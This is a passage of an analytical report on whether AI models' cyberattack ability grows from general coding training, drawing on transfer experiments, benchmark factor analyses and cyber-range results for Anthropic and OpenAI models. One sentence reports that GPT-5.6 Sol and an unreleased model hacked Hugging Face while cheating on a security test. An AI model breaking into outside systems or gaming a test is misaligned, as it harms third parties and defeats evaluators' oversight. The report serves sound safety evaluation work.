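| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 (−0.2 to 9.7) |
| DeepSWE | Larger new features | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 (−0.2 to 24.4) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hard command-line tasks | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 (1.8 to 26.8) |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder, longer command-line tasks | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 (2.5 to 20.8) |
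| Terminal-Bench 4 | A corrected version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 (0.6 to 16.5) |
| SWE-Marathon | Complete systems that take hours to build | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 (−3.2 to 42.3) |

The largest gain, 20 points on SWE-Marathon, is also the least certain, because it comes from solving five tasks instead of one. Three of the six intervals include zero. But the average gain over the five independent sets of tasks was 7.0 points, with an interval of 3.0 to 11.0, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. The results still come from one training run, by a company with an interest in showing that such tasks are valuable.

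All six tests involve programming or command-line work, so the training and test tasks are more alike than in the office experiment. The skills still transferred somewhat beyond the training tasks. Four of the tests came out after the company had collected those tasks, and nothing in the training resembled the hours-long projects in SWE-Marathon. For two tests, the model also had to use control software it had not used in training.

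Mehta and colleagues compared attempts at the same task before and after training. The original model's failures on DeepSWE were mostly near misses, and the median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one task with 20 requirements, the model built almost everything but put two functions in the wrong place, and failed 16 of 137 checks. In other attempts, it tested only the cases its code was built to handle, deleted components it should have kept, or checked a result against the mistaken assumption that had produced it.

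After training, the model avoided these mistakes on the tasks it newly solved. One SWE-Marathon task asked for a program that unpacks compressed files, on a machine with no existing unpacker to compare it with. The model first wrote a compressor so it could check whether its unpacker recovered the original files. None of the 1,700 training tasks involved compression. Despite the extra checking, the model's median attempt on DeepSWE fell from 150 steps to 98.

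The researchers conclude that "a way of finishing work" transferred, rather than domain knowledge, most of which the model already had. This knowledge includes facts and techniques, such as how a compression format stores data. Building an independent check before trusting a result is a working habit that is useful in any subject. The near misses support the conclusion, because a model that completes most of a feature evidently knows how to build it. The paired examples are weaker support, because the researchers mainly read tasks that the model had failed before training and passed afterwards, so they were unlikely to notice habits that had got worse. They also did not measure knowledge directly, for example by giving both versions of the model the same quiz on software.

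### What would have to be true for attacks

Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 3 include some security tasks, but Mehta and colleagues don't report scores by subject. Their result could extend to skill at cyberattacks, but only under certain conditions.

Training in another domain can improve a model's habits, but better habits can't make up for missing knowledge, so the model must already know the relevant techniques. It probably knows them for common kinds of flaw, which textbooks and published exploits cover at length. It is less likely to know a way past a recent defence such as Chrome's V8 sandbox, because much less has been written about it. The six-domain experiment by Cheng, Hao and colleagues fits this, since training in other domains mostly helped in subjects that pretraining had covered well.

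The model's failures must also be ones that better habits can fix. A model that passes 86% of the tests mainly needs to be more careful, but one stuck inside a sandbox may already be careful enough and not know how to get out. On Firefox, Claude Opus 4.8 often gained partial control but seldom completed an exploit, which could reflect either problem. Reading the failed attempts might show which, but counting successes can't.

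Finally, the habits have to suit the work, and some plainly do. Trying inputs that a program's author didn't think of is close to what vulnerability hunters do. In another task, the trained Kimi model wrote an emulator to check a hardware design, and an attacker could use the same approach to study a device. Other habits fit less well. Kimi learned to work through every requirement in a specification, but an attacker usually has no specification and wants the program to do something its author didn't intend. Taking care not to break existing features is also less useful in an attack, although many exploits have to keep the target program running. Overall, these habits seem likely to help more with finding flaws than with exploiting them, as the mixed account predicts.

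### Why small models and short tasks can mislead

Apart from the two Surge AI experiments, most of this evidence comes from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their scores can depend mostly on whether they format answers correctly, so a change in formatting can look like positive or negative transfer. Small models also have less knowledge to draw on when they apply good working habits. The benefit of training may also depend on size. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues gave their fully trained models many attempts at each logic puzzle, the 7-billion-parameter model stopped gaining from extra attempts after about 32, while the 32-billion-parameter model was still improving. A failure to find transfer in a small model is therefore weak evidence about a large one.

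Experiments can also underestimate transfer if they use only short tasks. Catching and correcting mistakes helps mainly over many steps, so measuring only short answers could miss most of the benefit.

Easy tests can exaggerate transfer. In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, training on mathematics raised scores on HumanEval, a coding test, by 24.4 points, but raised scores on AIME, a much harder mathematics test, by only 6.6. Exploit development is also hard, so a gain on HumanEval is a poor guide to whether a model has improved at it.

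Much of the evidence on small models also comes from the Qwen family, which may be unusually easy to improve. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Llama model of similar size on the same kinds of mathematics puzzle. The Qwen model gained 9.7 points on MATH, an established set of competition problems, while the Llama model gained 1.1.

### The missing experiment

A search for a study that trained a model only on ordinary software tasks, and measured its attack skill before and after, turned up none, although *Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports that existing coding agents did worse than a general model on capture-the-flag tasks. The experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers would take several copies of one open model, keep one as it is, and train each of the others differently:

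| Training | Compare its attack score with | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software tasks, with security-related repairs removed | The untrained copy | Transfer from programming alone |
| Ordinary software tasks, including security-related repairs | The copy trained without those repairs | The effect of bug fixing that borders on security work |
| A mixture of ordinary software tasks and attack tasks | The copy trained on all the ordinary software tasks | What targeted training adds |
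| Long office tasks without programming | The untrained copy | Transfer of general working habits |

Every trained copy should get the same amount of computing time, and each kind of training needs several runs because results can vary by chance. Only one of the four kinds teaches attacks, and researchers unwilling to do that could leave it out and still measure transfer.

The tests should score finding flaws and exploiting them separately, with partial credit for intermediate stages. They should use flaws that became public after the model's pretraining data ended, so that the model can't rely on published answers. They should also include long tasks unrelated to security, which would help researchers tell whether greater reliability alone explains a gain.

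Many models refuse to carry out attacks, and further training can change how often they refuse. A model that refuses less often will score higher even if it has learned nothing new, so the researchers would have to count refusals separately or start from a model that doesn't refuse. They should also give the copy without the further training many attempts at each task, to distinguish a skill it never shows from one it shows rarely.

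The number of test tasks also matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the true success rate from 10% to 20% at the usual 5% significance threshold, researchers need about 200 tasks for each copy, if they treat the two sets of results as independent. ExploitBench, with 41 vulnerabilities, would be too small unless its partial scores provided enough extra information, but ExploitGym, with several hundred, would be large enough.

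A small version of the experiment would need little computing power. The training runs by Yin and colleagues took about three hours each on a single machine with eight processors. But a model of that size would probably fail at almost every exploit both before and after training, so the result would mean little. Surge AI's run on the trillion-parameter Kimi model used 64 processors, which is modest by the standards of the leading companies. That trained model already exists, so Surge AI could get a first answer by running attack tests on it and on the original. It would also have to report how many of the 1,700 tasks involved security.

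## Whether attack scores rise with general ability across models

Without that experiment, the next best evidence comes from comparing finished models. If attack skill is a by-product of general training, models with more general ability should also be better at attacks. Scores on different ordinary tests rise together, and attack scores have risen quickly over the same period. This doesn't yet show how closely attack skill follows general ability, or whether one causes the other.

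### The general ability factor

When researchers give many models many tests, the models that do well on one test usually do well on the others. A general ability factor is a single number for each model that accounts for as much of this agreement as possible. If every test is put on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the simplest version is:

score = *λ* × *g* + *e*

Here *g* is the model's general ability, and the loading *λ* is how strongly the test depends on it. The term *e* covers everything else, including special training, quirks of the test and luck. If two tests share nothing except *g*, their correlation should equal the product of their loadings. For example, if coding has a loading of 0.9 and attack skill has a loading of 0.8, the correlation should be 0.72.

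With a loading of 0.8 for attack skill, four invented models might look like this:

| Model | General ability | Predicted attack score | Actual attack score | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −0.8 | −0.7 | +0.1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| C | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | +1.0 |
| D | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 | −1.0 |

C and D have the same general ability, but C is much better at attacks than that ability predicts, as a model with a lot of attack practice might be. The gaps between actual and predicted attack scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 (√(1 − 0.8²)), so about one model in ten would have a gap of at least 1.0 in either direction by chance.

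*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied this kind of analysis to a public leaderboard as of July 2026. The leaderboard had scores on all twelve tests for 96 configurations, each a model at one level of reasoning effort. Every pair of tests was positively correlated, and the average rank correlation was 0.79, where 1 would mean that two tests put the configurations in the same order. A comparison with random data supported only one factor. One component captured 79.4% of the variation. If all twelve tests correlated at exactly 0.79, it would capture 81%, from the formula (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* for *n* tests that all correlate at *r*.

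Summarizing a model's ability in a single number loses some information. Zhu also predicted models' scores on tests of paid professional work and tool use from their scores on the other tests. A plain average of the other tests explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%.

Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, studied more than 4,000 open models on six tests and also found a strong general factor, which rose steadily with the number of parameters. Instruction following was an exception because, after controlling for the general factor, it depended heavily on whether a model had been tuned to follow instructions and almost not at all on the model's size. Targeted training can therefore raise one skill well above what general ability predicts, even when most skills rise together.

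### Where attack tests fit in

None of the six tests in *AI Cartography* measures attack skill. Zhu's twelve tests don't either, apart from a few security tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The loading of 0.8 in the example is invented, and these studies don't provide a real figure.

*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) analyzes ten models' scores on 23 security tasks. One component explained 95% of the variation, so models that were good at one security task were nearly always good at the others. But the analysis covers only security, so it can't establish whether those scores rise with general ability. Developers could have produced the same result by training security skills together, even if those skills had little connection to mathematics or ordinary coding.

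Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* compares 15 tests from several domains. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between tests in the same domain and 0.68 between tests in different domains, although another Epoch AI page reverses the two figures. The tests' correlations with Epoch AI's index of general ability ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. These correlations are somewhat inflated because the index is built from the same tests. General ability would explain about a fifth of the variation in scores on an attack test that correlated with it at 0.46, and about nine-tenths at 0.96.

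Epoch AI's index of cyber skill uses tests that are not part of the general index, so comparing the two indices model by model would give a fair estimate of how closely attack skill follows general ability.

### Epoch AI's cyber index

The cyber index gives each test a difficulty and each model a single ability, so it can compare models that took different tests. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a 90% interval of one to five months.

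Much of Mythos Preview's lead came from ExploitGym, ExploitBench, the British institute's cyber ranges and a set of 405 smart contracts that had been exploited in real life, which all require working attacks. On two older tests, Cybench and CyberGym, Mythos Preview scored so close to the highest achievable score that the tests could no longer measure its full lead. One of the roughly fifteen tests measures defence, by having models write rules for detecting intruders.

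Mythos Preview was clearly above the trend line for exploit development, but there is no such line for vulnerability discovery. The smart-contract test includes finding the flaw, but a model gets credit only if it also exploits it. To assess discovery, Epoch AI had to rely on reports from companies that used the model. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers but said it had found no entirely new classes of flaw. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in discovery was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

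By July 2026 a second company, OpenAI, had a model far above the old trend. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) placed GPT-5.6 Sol alongside the Mythos models. In the incident the title refers to, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a security test. They used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities, so high scores on these tests correspond to an ability to attack real systems.

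A place above the trend line is still no proof of extra attack practice, because the model's general ability may have jumped too.

### Two companies in one month

Models from Anthropic and OpenAI both reached a new level of attack ability in April 2026. The AI Security Institute (AISI) gave them the same tests, including expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The first three expert scores below, and the score for Opus 4.7, come from The Decoder's report on AISI's results.

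| Model | Company | Expert tasks solved | "The Last Ones" completed | Average steps out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 68.6% | 3 of 10 attempts | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 71.4% | 2 of 10 attempts | about 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 52.4% | none | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 48.6% | not given | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | not given | none | 16 |

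In its April report, AISI had given Mythos Preview 73% on the expert tasks, so even the same model's score varies by a few points. All four percentages are consistent with 21 tasks attempted five times each. If AISI calculated them that way, GPT-5.5 succeeded in three more of its 105 attempts than Mythos Preview did.

AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts, compared with three for GPT-5.5, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The newer version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. No model had completed that range before. The gap on "The Last Ones" alone could be due to chance, since two models that both succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more completions in about a quarter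 of such comparisons. But Epoch AI's index also puts the newer version ahead.

The near tie is evidence against one company having a secret method, but it doesn't rule out targeted training, because both companies could have added attack practice at about the same time. They watch each other's results and hire from the same small group of researchers, so their training could develop in parallel without either copying the other's secrets.

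### How fast attack skill has grown

Attack scores were already rising steeply before Mythos Preview. OpenAI reported that success on its capture-the-flag tasks rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. The later model was specialised for coding, which fits the by-product account, but the scores don't show how much security work its training included.

AISI measures growth by the length of security task a model can complete. It estimates how long each of its self-contained tasks would take a human expert, then finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length for the best models was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate was every 4.7 months. Over a year, the first rate multiplies the length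 by 2.8 and the second by 5.9.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded what either rate predicted. At the faster rate, Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes in seven months. The true trend was somewhat higher, because Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the best model of its time. But Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Because AISI had only six such tasks and few human timings for them, it could no longer estimate how long a task the model could handle.

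Coding skill grew at nearly the same pace as attack skill. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures software tasks in a similar way, and AISI calculated from its results that the length of tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. This is some of the best evidence that the two skills rise together, because both scales use human working time. Adding Mythos Preview to the software data only shortened the doubling time to 4.0 months. Its attack skill might have jumped further than its coding skill, but one extra model rarely changes a fitted trend by much. When AISI left out any single earlier model, its estimate for attack tasks stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

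### GPT-6 and open models

AISI expected its next range, Zero Energy, to last longer. It spent five months building the simulated network with the security firm SpecterOps, and gave it stronger defences than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both of these OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse.

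The newer model was also much faster. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429 over 11 runs. Both models built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Constantin also reports a misconfiguration that may have affected the test's difficulty.

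Other tests show a less abrupt rise than a jump from no successes to success every time, which looks like a new ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 226 challenges involving real software and hardware with no planted flaws. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but neither solved any in the most difficult group. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%.

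GPT-6 Astra's gains on Irregular's shorter tasks were uneven. Success at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%, but success at evasion, or avoiding detection, rose only from 51% to 52%, despite having plenty of room to improve. Either evasion depends little on whatever improved the model's other skills, or it needs practice that the model didn't get. In both cases, a single general factor predicts evasion poorly.

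Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trail the frontier by an amount that depends on the test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese models. On short security tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but did worse than the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the range.

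Both open models were therefore further behind on long attacks than on short ones. AISI notes that this could reflect a lack of attack skill at a particular step or a general difficulty with long tasks. Testing the same models on long tasks unrelated to security would help to distinguish these explanations. If they were equally far behind on those tasks, a general difficulty with long tasks would be enough to explain the results.

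### Why scores could rise together without transfer

Suppose one company doubles both the coding training and the attack training it gives each new model, and neither improves the other skill. A second company trains its models only on coding, which improves attack skill by transfer. At both companies, coding and attack scores rise together from one model to the next, so an outsider who saw only the scores could not tell which company was which.

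This common-cause objection applies to nearly all evidence from comparing models. Over the same few years, developers have added coding, reasoning and security tasks to training, made models larger and improved their pretraining data. For instance, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to find vulnerabilities as well as to program.

Release date is a rough proxy for what developers add over time. In Zhu's data, it accounts for about half the variation in the general factor. Two tests that followed release date this closely but had nothing else in common would still correlate at about 0.5. Release date could therefore account for a good part of the average correlation of 0.79, though probably not all.

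Zhu also removed the effect of release date from every test and repeated the analysis. In a version with three factors, the first factor's share of the variation common to the tests fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. There are too few data to say how large the drop is, and its 95% interval includes zero. Kearns made a similar adjustment for model size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Zhu reports that this adjustment lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48.

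Adjusting for release date removes some of the transfer that the comparison is meant to detect, because later models are better partly due to better general training. The adjustment can also leave in correlations that transfer didn't cause. Among models released in the same month, a richer company can afford more of every kind of training, so its models will tend to score higher on everything even if no skill transfers.

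### What would tell the explanations apart

The most useful cases are models whose coding and attack skills differ sharply. A model that is excellent at coding but poor at attacks, like model D in the example, would count against strong transfer, provided that it had similar knowledge and applied equal effort to both kinds of task.

Meta's Code World Model (CWM) is a partial case. This 32-billion-parameter model beats open models of similar size on software engineering tests and competes with larger ones. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares its attack skill with that of three larger open models. Each model had ten attempts at every practical task.

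| Test | CWM | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks solved, out of 40 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 7 |
| Average share of steps completed in breaking into practice machines | 41.0% | 53.7% | 41.9% | 54.2% |
| Exploits written for compiled programs, out of 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Multiple-choice questions on cyber attack | 63.6% | 69.0% | 61.4% | 70.5% |

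Meta concluded that CWM was at or below the level of the other models. But on the capture-the-flag tasks it equalled Qwen3-Coder, which has 480 billion parameters, so its attack skill on that test was in line with its coding ability. It did worse on the practice machines, where the testers told each model what kinds of vulnerability were present and gave it the correct result whenever it failed a step. This help made persistence matter less and may have made knowledge matter more. The two models that did best on the multiple-choice questions also completed the most steps on these machines. CWM may have done worse there because its small size limits how much it knows, rather than because its coding skill failed to transfer.

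The scores in this comparison are also too low to show much about whether attack skill rises with general ability. No model took over any of the ten practice machines, and gpt-oss-120b sometimes described an attack without carrying it out, possibly because of its safety training. Meta's researchers found that the models failed at writing exploits partly because they lost track of long sequences and guessed instead of using a debugger. Ordinary agent training might fix both faults. The models also couldn't invent techniques that weren't already widely documented, and keeping better track of sequences or using a debugger would help less with that.

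Comparing versions of one model would be cleaner, since they usually share the same pretraining. The version of Mythos Preview released to Anthropic's partners scored well above the early one on Epoch AI's index. If the two versions have the same number of parameters, as seems likely, size cannot explain the difference, and some of the model's attack skill must have come from later training. Anthropic could show which kind of training was responsible by publishing coding and attack scores from several stages of the run, along with the tasks the model practised between them. If attack scores rose while the model practised only coding, that would be strong evidence that coding skill transfers to attacks.

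Outsiders can also compare models that are equally able in general but come from developers with different policies on training models to carry out attacks. The policy is unknown for most models. Claude Opus 5 is an exception, because Anthropic has said that it intentionally avoided training the model on cyber tasks, and AISI has tested the model.

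## What happened when Anthropic left cyber training out

Claude Opus 5 comes closer than any other model to a natural experiment on whether attack skill arises from general training. Anthropic says it kept both Opus 5 and an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, away from cyber tasks. It published their attack scores alongside those of Claude Mythos 5, its best model at attacks at the time. Opus 5 should have scored near Opus 4.8 if attack skill depends on practice, or near Mythos 5 if it follows general ability. Its scores fell between the two and varied a great deal from test to test.

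### Reducing the skill and leaving it out

Anthropic first took a more ambitious approach, trying to reduce Claude Opus 4.7's cyber skills during training without weakening its other skills. If finding a vulnerability takes the same reading, testing and persistence as fixing a bug, a developer can't remove much of a model's cyber skill without making it worse at programming.

It is unclear how well Anthropic's attempt to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skills worked. Opus 4.7 did much worse than Mythos Preview on AISI's expert security tasks, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 describes both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 as much less capable than Mythos 5 at cyber tasks. But measuring the effect of the attempt would require comparing Opus 4.7 with a version trained the same way except for that attempt.

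Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May 2026, and Anthropic judged that it did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Opus 5 followed on 24 July. Anthropic wrote in the announcement that it had avoided training either model on cyber tasks, but that Opus 5 had still improved substantially at them because it was more capable in general. In the system card, Anthropic wrote more cautiously that the skill "likely" came from general improvements. That caution is reasonable because a developer can only infer which of its training tasks made the model better at attacks.

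### The scores

Anthropic ran five tests on Opus 5 with the production safeguards switched off, so filters that block attack requests did not lower the scores.

- **OSS-Fuzz** is the company's internal test on open-source software. The model starts from a point where a fully patched program takes in data, and it gets no hints about where a flaw might be. The version for Opus 5 had about 830 of these entry points, from 228 projects.
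- **Firefox 147** starts from 50 kinds of crash that Claude Opus 4.6 had found in the browser. The model has to work out which crashes are useful and build an exploit that copies a secret file. It makes five attempts for each kind, 250 in all, and gets half marks for controlling one of the processor's small storage slots, called registers.
- **ExploitBench** gives the model a vulnerable version of V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and other web-page code, and the patch that repairs it. Anthropic ran five attempts on each of the 41 flaws, then five more in which the test software told the model to keep trying if it stopped early.
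- **CyScenarioBench** simulates long attacks on networks. Anthropic used nine of its scenarios.
- **ExploitGym** asks for working exploits of 869 known vulnerabilities. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as much better than Opus 4.8 and approaching Mythos 5 when each attempt had a two-hour limit. Each model judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw, which makes this comparison less reliable.

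A simple way to compare the results is to ask how much of the distance from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 the company covered without cyber training:

share of gap closed = (Opus 5 − Opus 4.8) / (Mythos 5 − Opus 4.8)

On Firefox, Opus 4.8 produced full exploits in 8.8% of attempts, Opus 5 in 52.4% and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. The share is therefore (52.4 − 8.8) / (88.4 − 8.8) = 43.6 / 79.6, or about 55%. The same calculation gives very different answers elsewhere:

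| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: entry points with at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| ExploitBench: average steps out of 16, with prompts to keep trying | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| Firefox: at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| ExploitBench: full exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
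| Firefox: full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench: attacks completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete takeovers | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

On each of the three tests that grade partial progress, Opus 5 closed more of the gap in the early stages than at the end. This fits the mixed account, but a small difference in reliability per step could also explain it. Once Opus 5 had partial control in Firefox, it completed the exploit 60% of the time, compared with 98% for Mythos 5. If completing the exploit took 20 equally hard steps, Opus 5 would be succeeding at each step about 97.5% of the time and Mythos 5 about 99.9%.

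The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is more informative than the remaining gap, because Anthropic says it followed the same policy for both models. In eight weeks, the number of full exploits rose from 2 to 99 on ExploitBench and from 22 to 131 on Firefox. Both models cost $5 per million input tokens (words or word fragments) and $25 per million output tokens, so they are probably similar in size. If Anthropic's description of the training is right, Opus 5 made these gains without the attack practice or the much larger model that the mixed account requires.

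Part of that improvement may have other sources. Opus 5's knowledge extends to May 2026, and Anthropic's researchers had been writing publicly about their Firefox work since March, so its training data may have covered some of the relevant techniques. It could also have picked up attack skill from synthetic training data, if a Mythos model wrote some of it. AI companies do worry about skills spreading this way. *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Sonnet 5.5 has safeguards against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output. Opus 5's training may also have included repairs of security-related bugs as ordinary coding practice.

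### How much weight the percentages can bear

The 99% for OSS-Fuzz may reflect a ceiling in the test rather than Opus 5 having caught up at finding flaws. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, scored 78.7% on the same measure, so three models of differing skill scored within 1.3 points of one another. The remaining fifth of the entry points may contain no flaw that a crash would reveal, or only very difficult ones. The number of complete takeovers continued to rise, from 13 for Mythos 5 to 17 for Mythos 5.1.

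Anthropic also took the Firefox results as a sign that Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities. This reading is doubtful because the model starts from crashes that another model has already found, and partial control of the browser is an early stage of exploit development. The evidence that the two models were equally good at finding vulnerabilities therefore comes almost entirely from OSS-Fuzz, where a ceiling effect makes differences hard to see.

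The 31% for complete takeovers has a different weakness: it rests on only 4 successes by Opus 5 and 13 by Mythos 5. If two equally good models produced 17 takeovers between them, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 20. If the takeovers are independent, the data are compatible with Opus 5 having a success rate anywhere from less than a tenth of Mythos 5's to nearly equal to it. The Firefox gap is much more certain because the counts are larger, at 131 exploits against 221.

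CyScenarioBench is fragile for a similar reason. It has nine scenarios, each worth 11 points, so Opus 5's 13-point deficit to Mythos 5 amounts to little more than one scenario. *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開 GPT-6 Astra・Opus 5との性能比較、サイバー能力と安全対策を整理* (三村, 2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 53.0% in a September comparison, 19 points above its July result. Anthropic must have changed the scenarios or the conditions, so the July and September scores should not be used in the same calculation.

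Opus 5 could also have scored lower because it refused tasks or gave up early. Switching off the external filters doesn't stop a model from refusing, and Anthropic found that Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model it tested. But Opus 5 gained at least partial control in 87% of its Firefox attempts, so it can't have refused many of them. It also doesn't seem to have given up early very often, since telling it to keep trying on ExploitBench raised its average only from 9.62 steps to 10.14.

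### The British tests

AISI found a much smaller difference between Opus 5 and the Mythos models. It tested early versions of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges, allowing 100 million tokens per attempt, and judged that, overall, Opus 5 performed similarly to both Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic reprinted AISI's findings.

On "The Last Ones", the attack on a corporate network, Opus 5 succeeded in eight of ten attempts. "Doing Life" is a similar range with basic defences. Every machine has anti-virus software, administrators have disabled old and insecure protocols, and computers must sign their traffic so that an intruder can't alter it unnoticed. No model had completed it. Opus 5 got as far as step 22 of 23, one step further than either Mythos model, but on average it completed fewer steps than they did.

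Neither model size nor training policy alone would explain the results on "Cooling Tower", the industrial range. Mythos Preview got further than the other three models and was the only one to finish. Opus 5, which Anthropic says had no cyber tasks in its training, came second. It got further on average than Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, even though Mythos 5 is newer than Mythos Preview.

The ranges may show less of a gap because they need less exploit development. AISI builds them around common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. Finding a password on one machine and trying it on the next takes patience and good record-keeping more than a new way to corrupt memory, and ordinary agent training rewards patience and record-keeping. AISI judged Opus 5 capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once inside, and about as capable as the Mythos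 models. If that is right, leaving out cyber tasks did little to limit attacks that rely on these common weaknesses.

But CyScenarioBench also tests long attacks, and Opus 5 was well behind Mythos 5 there. The results may differ because a noisy attack can provoke a response on CyScenarioBench but not on AISI's ranges. Chance could also explain much of the disagreement, since CyScenarioBench has only nine scenarios and AISI's test has only three ranges.

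### A strong programmer that lagged at exploits

Opus 5 had a lower attack score even though it was roughly as good as Claude Fable 5 at ordinary work. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, but Anthropic sells it to the public with stronger safeguards. On Frontier-Bench, a test of software engineering, Opus 5 beat every other model and more than doubled Opus 4.8's score. Its best result on CursorBench, a programming test, was within 0.5% of Fable 5's. It beat Fable 5 on tests of operating a computer and completing business tasks. Anthropic also rated it comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research, though not more capable than Fable 5 overall.

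Opus 5 scored 36 points below Mythos 5 on Firefox. If coding ability alone determined exploit skill, the two should have matched, so they must differ in something that matters a lot for exploits and little for ordinary programming. Opus 5's lack of attack practice is an obvious candidate, and the newsletter writer thezvi gives it as part of the explanation.

The other possible explanation is that Opus 5 is a smaller model than Fable 5. Anthropic sells it at half the price, and cheaper models are often smaller, though price is only a rough guide because it also depends on the company's margins and on how efficiently it runs the model. But thezvi also suggests that most practical tasks don't need the qualities of a very large model, which would explain how Opus 5 could keep up on those tasks while trailing at exploits.

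Model size plausibly matters more for exploits than for routine programming because a larger model retains more facts that appear only rarely in its training text, such as exactly how one version of a browser arranges objects in memory. An attacker sometimes has nowhere to look up such facts. Routine programming uses knowledge that appears millions of times, and a programmer can look up the rest.

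### The problem of Mythos Preview

A large model without attack training would make the two explanations easier to separate, and Mythos Preview may be one. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained that model for its attack skills either. Yet Mythos Preview produced full exploits in 70.8% of attempts on Firefox, compared with 52.4% for Opus 5, and achieved 12 complete takeovers on OSS-Fuzz, compared with four for Opus 5.

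If Anthropic trained neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 5 on attacks, Mythos Preview's 18.4-point lead on Firefox must come from size, data or other general training. That lead is about half of the 36.0 points by which Opus 5 trailed Mythos 5. For complete takeovers, Mythos Preview's lead is eight of the nine by which Opus 5 trailed Mythos 5. The true contribution of size could be larger, because Opus 5 is three months newer than Mythos Preview and had better general training. A model as large as Mythos Preview with Opus 5's training might have done better than either.

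On this reading, much of the apparent effect of leaving out cyber training is due to scale. But the reading depends on the word "explicitly" in Anthropic's statement. The statement could still be true if Mythos Preview's general training had included some security exercises, and those might account for its lead.

Sonnet 5 gives some separate evidence that size matters. It is smaller than the Opus models, and Anthropic attributed whatever cyber skill it had to general capability. It came out after Opus 4.8 but did worse at attacks, completing 3.3% of those on CyScenarioBench, against 24.4% for Opus 4.8, and producing no full exploits on ExploitBench. Opus 5 also trailed Mythos 5 in biological research, and leaving out cyber tasks is unlikely to explain that gap.

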